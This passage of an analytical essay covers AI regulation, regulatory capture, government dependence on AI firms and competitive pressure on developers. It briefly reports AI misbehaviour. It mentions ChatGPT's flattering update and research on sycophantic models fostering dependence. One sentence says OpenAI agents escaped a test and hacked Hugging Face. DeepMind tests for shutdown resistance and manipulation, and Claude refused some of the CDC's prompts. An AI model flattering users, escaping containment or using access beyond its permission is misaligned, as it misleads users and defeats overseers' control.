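Amodei's next proposal, on 30 November, was much stricter. It set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can help build better AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under it, the government could block dangerous training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

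Such a wait could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on how Congress wrote it. If it applied only to a model stronger than every rival's, the leading developer would lose part of its lead. If it applied to every developer's next model, the leader would stay ahead and could spread its spending over a longer period.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he argued that Anthropic was using fear to promote regulation that damaged start-ups. The plan may still matter because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Their leaders have joined calls for an AI law, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles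 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

Sacks and the safety advocates accuse Anthropic of nearly opposite things. Sacks thinks it wants rules strict enough to hurt start-ups, while the advocates think its draft was too weak to restrain Anthropic. A single law could both hurt start-ups and fail to restrain Anthropic if it required a lot of paperwork from every company but gave the government little power to stop them. But evidence for one accusation isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

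### Three ways to respond

One response is to avoid laws written specifically for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that new technologies, from the printing press to social media, repeatedly cause wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. Legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, so they depend on the companies they want to regulate. Agencies then find it slow and legally risky to update the rules, which can preserve early designs and protect the companies that already use them. Existing law on fraud, negligence and contracts applies to everyone and gives AI companies fewer clauses to lobby over.

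Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist, supports part of this argument. In *AI is hardly the first industry where the big guys demanded regulation* (2026), he rejects the common assumption that big business always wants the government to leave it alone. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), he objects to the word "capture" because the industry doesn't need to seize rules that it created. Anthropic's draft fits that description unusually well, since Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted.

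But general law mostly works after someone has suffered harm. A court can order a company to compensate the victims of a cyberattack, and the threat of paying may make developers more careful. That threat is weaker if the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Companies can also ask Congress to limit general law. Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft would probably have made it harder than it is now for a court to block a frontier model. Someone who trusts courts more than regulators therefore has a good reason to oppose the draft.

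Other critics want AI regulation and fear that companies use safety to avoid it. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use evaluations, alignment techniques and open model releases to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A company that already publishes its own safety tests can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary, or persuade them to copy the tests it chose. On this view, companies gain by defining safety before anyone else does. In the White House accord, for example, the president publicly credited the companies for promises that no court can enforce.

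The weakness of this argument is that a voluntary practice can also make regulation easier. Several developers had published safety policies before California made such policies compulsory, so legislators could see that companies were able to write them, and the companies could hardly call the requirement impossible. Voluntary testing may also reveal a real danger, whatever the company's motive. Yew and Judge identify a risk that deserves attention, but a company's use of safety language doesn't show that it is trying to avoid the law.

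The remaining response is to regulate AI but not let the companies design the rules. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) criticises Trump for claiming that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The toy law supports this position, since Congress reduced the burden on small producers without abolishing safety tests. The details of the rules also matter. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents an economic model of one company that creates a general-purpose AI system and others that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety standards for the adapters alone can make the final product less safe than no regulation. This could happen if the creator did less safety work because the adapters had to make up the difference. Adequate standards for both the creator and the adapters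 improve safety and performance. If this is right, a large developer that wants the law to regulate only uses of AI might shift costs to smaller companies and also make the public less safe.

Ball's proposal shows how legislators might use the industry's expertise without giving it control. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers, and could oversee those bodies and stop them from lowering their standards to compete. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. That protection could be worth a great deal to a large developer, so this plan could also benefit the industry at the public's expense if the certificates were too easy to get.

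Designing rules well is the best of these responses, but it requires legislators to resist the same lobbying that makes capture likely.

### Testing a proposal

The questions below are about the text of a bill, which anyone can read, because a company's motives are hard to observe. They follow from the arguments about cost, evaluators and weak federal rules, and they apply here to Anthropic's draft and to SB 53, the California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025.

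| Question | Anthropic's draft | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | Frontier developers | Mainly frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Does it spare small developers? | Probably, if they don't train frontier models | Yes, if they train with no more than 10²⁶ operations; smaller frontier developers have lighter duties |
| Who picks the evaluators? | In effect, the developers | Developers decide whether to use any |
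| Does it override other laws? | Yes, state laws on frontier AI | Only newer city and county rules on the same risks |
| Would it hurt Anthropic? | A little, but it also offers protection | A little |

SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. The developer with $50 million in revenue from the earlier example would avoid most of these duties even if it trained a frontier model, and all of them if it didn't, so the compliance-cost argument has little force against this law. One drawback of a revenue threshold is that a company suddenly faces new costs when it grows past $500 million, but a cost of $10 million would be only 2% of its revenue. A revenue threshold also partly solves a problem that Ball raises, which is that a fixed limit on training compute covers more and more small companies as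 compute gets cheaper.

SB 53 demands little. It doesn't require an outside evaluation or let the state block a model, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the law but already followed many of the practices it made compulsory, so the endorsement is only modest evidence that the company will accept burdensome rules.

Anthropic's draft does worse, mainly on evaluators and state law. It bans payments that depend on an evaluation's results, but an evaluator who reports too many problems could still be paid in full and then lose the next contract. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing evaluators would at least set a minimum standard.

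Overriding state law is not always a sign of capture. Fifty different laws could cost a small developer more than one strict federal law would. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws too, and few would say it favors Anthropic. The concern is what would replace the state laws. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which treats the slowness of political institutions as the main worry and compares them to a talking tree that takes a day to say hello.

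Hashim has a more sympathetic explanation for the draft's limits on the government, which is that the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic made the company want to protect itself. The government could use a power to block dangerous models to punish a company that the president dislikes, and a judge could prevent that. But a court could review the government's decisions without ignoring its expertise, and the draft could have told judges to weigh the danger to the public as well as the harm to the developer.

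On these tests, the draft looks more like an attempt to limit oversight of Anthropic than to shut out small rivals. It isn't capture as Wei and colleagues use the term, because Congress hasn't passed it. After the draft became public, critics were also able to force a promise of changes before any vote, which might not have happened if the text had stayed confidential.

Amodei's November plan is better evidence of sincerity. Embedded evaluators could find embarrassing problems, and Anthropic could lose a product if its training were blocked. The company has already begun working with these evaluators and has delayed training its next model. But an essay commits a company to less than a bill does, and a company risks little by proposing strict rules it doesn't expect to pass. When the new Congress starts drafting, Anthropic will have to decide whether to support licensed evaluators and a regulator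 that can tighten its standards, both of which its October draft left out.

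## What happens when governments depend on AI companies?

Governments buy services from the AI companies they regulate. If a government can't easily replace a company's services, that company may gain influence over policy even without lobbying.

### Four kinds of dependence

An agency is operationally dependent on a company if its work would stop or slow without the company's model or cloud service. This dependence grows one task at a time, usually because the service is good. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency needed Anthropic's help to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

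Expert dependence means only the company understands a system well enough to explain its failures or predict how the next version will behave. This dependence grows as models become more complex and as companies outbid governments for specialists. One appeals court judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Changing supplier doesn't solve this problem. In the California case, the US government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

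Informational dependence means that regulators know only what developers show them. It grows with the gap between the models a company sells and those it is still testing, because regulators can buy and examine a released model but can't examine an unreleased one that the company hasn't disclosed.

Fiscal dependence means that a country's growth and tax revenue rely on the AI industry. Ireland, where about ten companies pay more than half of all corporation tax, shows how relying on a few companies can influence a government. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. The Irish government fought the order for eight years and lost. It said it was defending its right to set its own tax policy, but it also had good reason not to upset its largest taxpayers.

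Governments can take on the industry's risks too. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that public guarantees, tax concessions and pension investments can leave households with the losses if the boom fails, while shareholders keep the gains if it succeeds. But a government that depends on the industry financially can still regulate it. When data centres strained Ireland's electricity grid, the energy regulator adopted a new policy on connecting them.

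### How an agency gets locked in

In August 2025, several AI companies offered their models to US federal agencies for almost nothing through the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. At these prices, an agency has little reason to compare suppliers carefully.

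During the first year, the staff write instructions that suit the model, connect it to the claims database and learn how it tends to respond. Marciniak notes that data, workflows, security procedures and skills can come to fit one supplier. The time needed for security approval also keeps rivals out. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it to support secret projects.

By the third year, the clerks who could assess a claim without the model have retired or moved to other jobs. Then the contract comes up for renewal. The most that the supplier can charge per year before the agency would do better to leave is

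highest price = r + c / n

where r is a rival's yearly price, c is the cost of switching and n is the length of the new contract in years. If a rival would charge $5 million, switching would cost $12 million and the contract lasts three years, the supplier can charge up to $9 million a year. If the old clerks were still there and could do the work for $7 million, it could charge only $7 million.

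In April 2025, the White House budget office tried to keep agencies from becoming dependent on one AI supplier by telling them to seek clear prices and data that they could take to another supplier. Its instructions don't cover national security systems.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, which unintentionally tested how locked in the government was. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it didn't know how much of its work relied on Claude. The Pentagon had built Claude into classified systems and took about seven months to remove it. Half a year of nearly free access had therefore not locked in most civilian agencies, though the court's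 account doesn't say how much work they lost. Lock-in seems to have depended more on how deeply an agency had built Claude into its systems than on the low price.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Trump's order ended a dispute over who decides how the military may use AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had installed.

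In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also threatened to obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The second threat only makes sense if the Pentagon would have been worse off without Claude.

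Anthropic refused. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but he and Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it didn't help during that time. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a security risk, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

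No deal followed, so the Pentagon had to switch to other models. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of too many systems, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

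Palantir, a defence contractor, had used Claude in Maven, its system for analysing intelligence. Its technology chief said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael's admission that relying on one model had been a mistake is more credible, because it reflects badly on the Pentagon. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to an AI portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

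Two courts reached different conclusions about the blacklisting, partly because Hegseth had used two laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with the company. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly.

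The appeals court's majority thought the risk remained even though Anthropic had no off switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using models that are "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request.

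The government had the stronger position in this dispute. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Pentagon found other suppliers within months because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold competing models. But the Pentagon kept Palantir's platform throughout, so the dispute doesn't show whether it could replace the software and cloud services that the models run on. Those markets may offer fewer alternatives.

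The government also found it harder to give up Anthropic's best model, Mythos. In April, while the ban was in force, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, and the White House discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using the model. Officials could apparently replace Claude with similar products from other companies, but could not replace a model that might find security flaws others missed.

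The government's strength is only partly reassuring, because if the government can ruin a supplier for speaking out, other developers may keep quiet about what their models can't do safely. Regulators would then know even less.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Times story.

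*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had themselves been telling officials since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Unnamed sources said the Trump administration asked the companies to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December the NSA disputed at least part of this account and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

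If the reports are right, the NSA depended on the companies for information about a threat in its own field. The companies chose to tell it about the progress, and it made a request instead of giving an order. But the companies also had reasons to cooperate. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

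That is considerable power over AI companies, but outsiders can't see how officials use it. VandeHei also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most advanced models. If he is right, the rest of the government depends on the companies and also on a secretive agency for expertise.

### Evaluators and universities

Public evaluators have less power than the NSA appears to have. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built their testing programmes on voluntary agreements with developers. A developer that disliked the results could give the evaluators less access next time.

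Voluntary access can also make accurate results misleading. Suppose developers build ten models, and their own tests suggest that two are dangerous. If they share only the other eight, an evaluator could truthfully report that it found no dangerous models. Developers don't always hide bad news, as their warnings about encryption show, but an evaluator without a right of access can't tell when they do. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission such a right for general-purpose models and lets it fine a company that refuses.

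A buyer can make testing a condition of sale. The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before the military used it, and Anthropic didn't supervise the tests. The tests gave the Pentagon better access than many regulators have, but only to models it was considering for use.

A government may want other things from the company it is evaluating. In July 2025 Britain signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. It covers using OpenAI's models in public services, possible investment in British data centres, and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. Ministers therefore have a reason to worry about how OpenAI would react to a damning report, even if the institute's scientists do not.

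Universities could provide independent expertise, but many of their researchers need the industry's help to study advanced AI. Marciniak argues that academics without much compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge developers' claims about their best models. Free cloud credits let academics do research they couldn't otherwise afford, but may steer them towards topics that suit the provider's products. Marciniak reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how often this happens. Open-weight models reduce researchers' dependence on developers, because researchers can study these models without asking permission, but the researchers still need compute.

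### Can governments still walk away?

One argument is that government dependence on AI companies is nothing new. Governments have bought ships, aircraft and computers from private companies for generations, and no supplier can pass a law, levy a tax or imprison anyone. The dispute with Anthropic supports this argument, because the Pentagon rejected the company's terms, threatened to compel it and then moved to its competitors.

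But a government can switch only if another supplier is good enough. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Elon Musk's companies, including SpaceX, which carried NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that the Pentagon and NASA needed most of them. SpaceX now owns xAI, which makes Grok. By adding Grok, the Pentagon became less dependent on any one AI model but more dependent on a company it already found hard to replace.

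Switching also takes time. The Pentagon had seven months because Claude kept working and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. An agency whose supplier went bankrupt or suffered a serious cyberattack might have only days.

A government can compel a company to make artillery shells more effectively than it can compel one to develop AI. It can order a factory to make more shells and then count them. It could also order a developer to hand over an existing model, but that model would soon be out of date. The next one would depend on researchers who could resign or do the minimum, and officials would struggle to tell whether poor results were deliberate or due to technical problems.

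The powers to tax and legislate last longer, since a company can't take them away. But legislators can't regulate a danger they haven't heard about, and they may not want to tax an industry that supports much of the economy.

Most agencies can still stop using AI companies' products. The Pentagon's ordinary office tools, for instance, are too limited for staff to rely on them heavily. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours of work on government systems, where the official couldn't build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox.

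The claim would be weaker if only two or three companies could build the best models, or if agencies lost the staff who can work without AI. The loss of skills would be harder to notice. Another official told Vincent that staff must run all their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule is partly meant to teach them a new skill, and it may well succeed. But an office that follows it for ten years may have nobody left who can do the work when the model is unavailable or tell when the model is wrong.

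## How do competition and money change what AI developers do?

A government that depends on an AI company also depends on how that company will behave in a few years. Even the company's leaders may not know this, because incentive drift happens without anyone deciding on it.

The drift among AI developers has several causes. A developer that spends an extra month on testing can lose customers to rivals. Investors expect a return, and a developer that will need more of their money next year can't easily disappoint them. Staff own shares, and they may be promoted more readily for launching products than for preventing accidents, because nobody sees the accidents they prevented. People who object may leave, which leaves fewer people inside to object next time. According to The Decoder, Jan Leike and other leading researchers left OpenAI in 2024, warning that it was putting growth ahead of safety.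 Managers also base decisions on proxies for the real aim, such as how many people use a chatbot each week.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose to work carefully or fast. In each cell, the first number is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A earns 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 1 by going fast and nothing by being careful. The same is true for B, so each does better by going fast whatever the other does. Both therefore earn 1, although they would have earned 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI industry.

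Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on speed. Against a careful rival, a fast developer earns 2, less than the 3 it would earn by being careful. Against a fast rival, it loses 1, whereas it would earn 0 by being careful. Both developers now choose care. If lobbying cuts the penalty to 0.5, speed earns 3.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, so both go fast again. Without a penalty, speed always earns 1 more than care in this game, so only a penalty above 1 makes care the better choice. Weak enforcement has the same effect as lobbying, because a penalty of 2 that companies expect to face one time in four is an expected penalty of only 0.5.

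Regulatory capture can cause incentive drift by lowering the penalty a company faces. Its staff could then behave differently even if they were just as conscientious as before.

But the developers lose from the cut. Each earned 3 under the full penalty and earns 0.5 afterwards. A developer might still lobby for the cut if it expects its rival to stay careful, and companies outside the game may have better reasons to. Chip makers and cloud companies, for example, sell more when developers race. In this game, it also makes sense for a company to race while asking for regulation if the regulation would bind its rivals too, though doing both can look hypocritical.

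Real developers face the same choice again with every new model, which makes care easier to sustain. Suppose each stays careful until the other goes fast, and from then on always goes fast. A developer that goes fast first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Staying careful is the better choice if the developer values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But developers must also be able to see what their rivals are doing and expect more rounds. Both conditions are doubtful in AI, because companies train models in private and a company may believe that the first developer to automate AI research will win for good.

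### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI tried to avoid this competition in its 2018 charter. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

When OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' returns at 100 times their money. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that without a cap, the company might be tempted to release something catastrophically dangerous, and that the cap was also a way to share AGI's benefits with society.

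In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. It completed the restructuring in October 2025, and shareholders now own ordinary stock with no cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%.

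Sam Altman had explained the change to employees in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published that May. He wrote that the cap made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI also needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions. Altman's point about competition addresses only one of the two original reasons for the cap. If many companies share the profits of AGI, there is less danger that one group of investors will take everything. But competition strengthens the temptation to release a dangerous model, as the game shows, so the safety reason for the cap had become more important.

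Some criticism of the restructuring goes too far. Gioino confuses shares with votes in writing that the nonprofit gave up 74% of its control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, can replace them at any time and keeps the committee that oversees safety. Gioino also reports that OpenAI removed all mention of safety from the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing. The remaining sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, is almost identical to the opening of the mission in the 2018 charter, so the deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI's goals changed.

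The better criticism is that the Foundation has less reason to restrain the company than its powers suggest. All but one of its directors also joined the company's board, though OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would not sit on both boards. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion and grows with the share price. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presents this as an advantage because a more successful company means more money for charity, but it also means the Foundation would lose money by delaying a profitable model. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that nonprofit control had already failed to protect OpenAI's mission (Axios, *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, 2025). The best evidence against his view would be a case in which the Foundation overruled the company even though doing so was expensive.

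The promise to help a rival may also have lapsed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out new principles for OpenAI that omitted this promise. He didn't explain the omission, although he committed to being open about when and why the principles change. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, so it hadn't formally withdrawn the promise. By then, investors valued Anthropic about as highly as OpenAI, so a rival could plausibly reach AGI first.

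### What happened to the safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. All three have revised these policies to account for less careful competitors.

| Developer | Early promise | Later change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safety measures can't keep up | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone; regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap | A lone pause would let less careful developers set the pace |
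| OpenAI | 2023: release only models whose remaining risk is "medium" or lower | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Such a release would change the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: set danger thresholds and aim to apply the policy by early 2025 | February 2025: following the policy may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Some safeguards do little for society unless everyone uses them |

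The reasons in the last column describe the bottom half of the game's choices, where a careful developer with a fast rival earns nothing and the rival releases the risky model anyway. Those reasons may well be correct, but if every developer reserves the right to relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI tried to limit this by promising to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

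Some revisions made the policies stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added tests for models that could manipulate people or resist being shut down. But that same year, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of its main catastrophic risks and covered it only under its ordinary usage rules.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

Competition for users can change a chatbot's behaviour even when no catastrophic risk is involved. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's explanation, attributes this to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its measurements looked good and the users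 who tried it seemed to like it.

Users' preferences make flattery hard to avoid. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other humans did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on ratings or return visits would therefore tend to produce a flattering model, even if nobody there wanted one.

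The evidence on dependence is less clear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

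Advertising strengthens the incentive to keep people talking. Each message from a user who sees advertisements can bring in more money, whereas each message from a subscriber who pays $20 a month adds to the company's costs. Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in the app. Outsiders can check the first promise by comparing answers with and without advertisements. The second is harder to check because training for user satisfaction can also increase the time people spend in the app.

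Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters, depended on engagement more than most AI companies did. A 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. Other families also sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, more than a year after the first lawsuit, and agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December it said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

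Lawsuits accusing Character.AI of getting teenagers hooked may have contributed to its bankruptcy, but so may Google's hiring of its founders in 2024 and the expense of running chatbots for millions of people who mostly pay nothing. Any penalty from the lawsuits came too late to protect the children whose families sued. Users' intimate conversations were still an asset to sell in bankruptcy. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the attorneys general objected. Character.AI says that user data will move to the buyer, except data from users under 18.

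### Evidence that developers can resist

People inside the companies have tried to ease the competitive pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

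The letter is evidence against a crude version of incentive drift, in which money and competition stop staff from seeing a danger. It supports the game-theory explanation, since people who said they couldn't slow down alone asked for a way to do it together. But signing required little sacrifice, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the signers were hardly defying management.

Some developers have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its AI agents escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. The company also moved more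 than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have valued the company's caution, or they may have expected it to cost very little.

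Forecasters at the AI Futures Project would support the second explanation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in their model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate they think is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic can continue its other research and improve its methods using the models it has, and the next pretraining run will benefit from those improvements.

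What a developer holds back therefore matters more than how long it waits. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, this shorter wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model as Lifland and found a delay of 37 days before superintelligence. All of these estimates depend on one group's model of a process nobody has yet observed.

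Even a complete stop would achieve little if only one company did it. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops all research for a year. The rival reaches the same capability two months later than Anthropic would have, so the world gains two months and Anthropic loses its lead. In general,

time gained = the shorter of the pause and the lead

Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If rivals neither sped up nor slowed down in response, one American company could therefore gain a few months at most by slowing down, and all of them together could gain up to a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". Gaining that much time would probably require China to slow down too, or export controls to hold it back.

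The delay might achieve more than the two-to-three-day estimate measures. Anthropic said it aimed to make the model safer and its weights harder to steal, and six weeks of work could help with both. The delay might also influence rivals. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which developers attract good staff by taking care. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says the companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, developers gain more from taking care than they do in the game. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, and that this makes its rivals race harder on both superintelligence and safety.

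### Telling drift from learning

A company may change a promise because it has learned something, so the change alone doesn't prove drift. One sign of learning is that the company names a discovery that could have turned out differently. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about publishing GPT-2, an early language model. He now considers the worry misplaced and says it led OpenAI to release models step by step and watch what happened. People can dispute that lesson, but he does state it, and he gave no such reason for leaving out the promise to help a rival.

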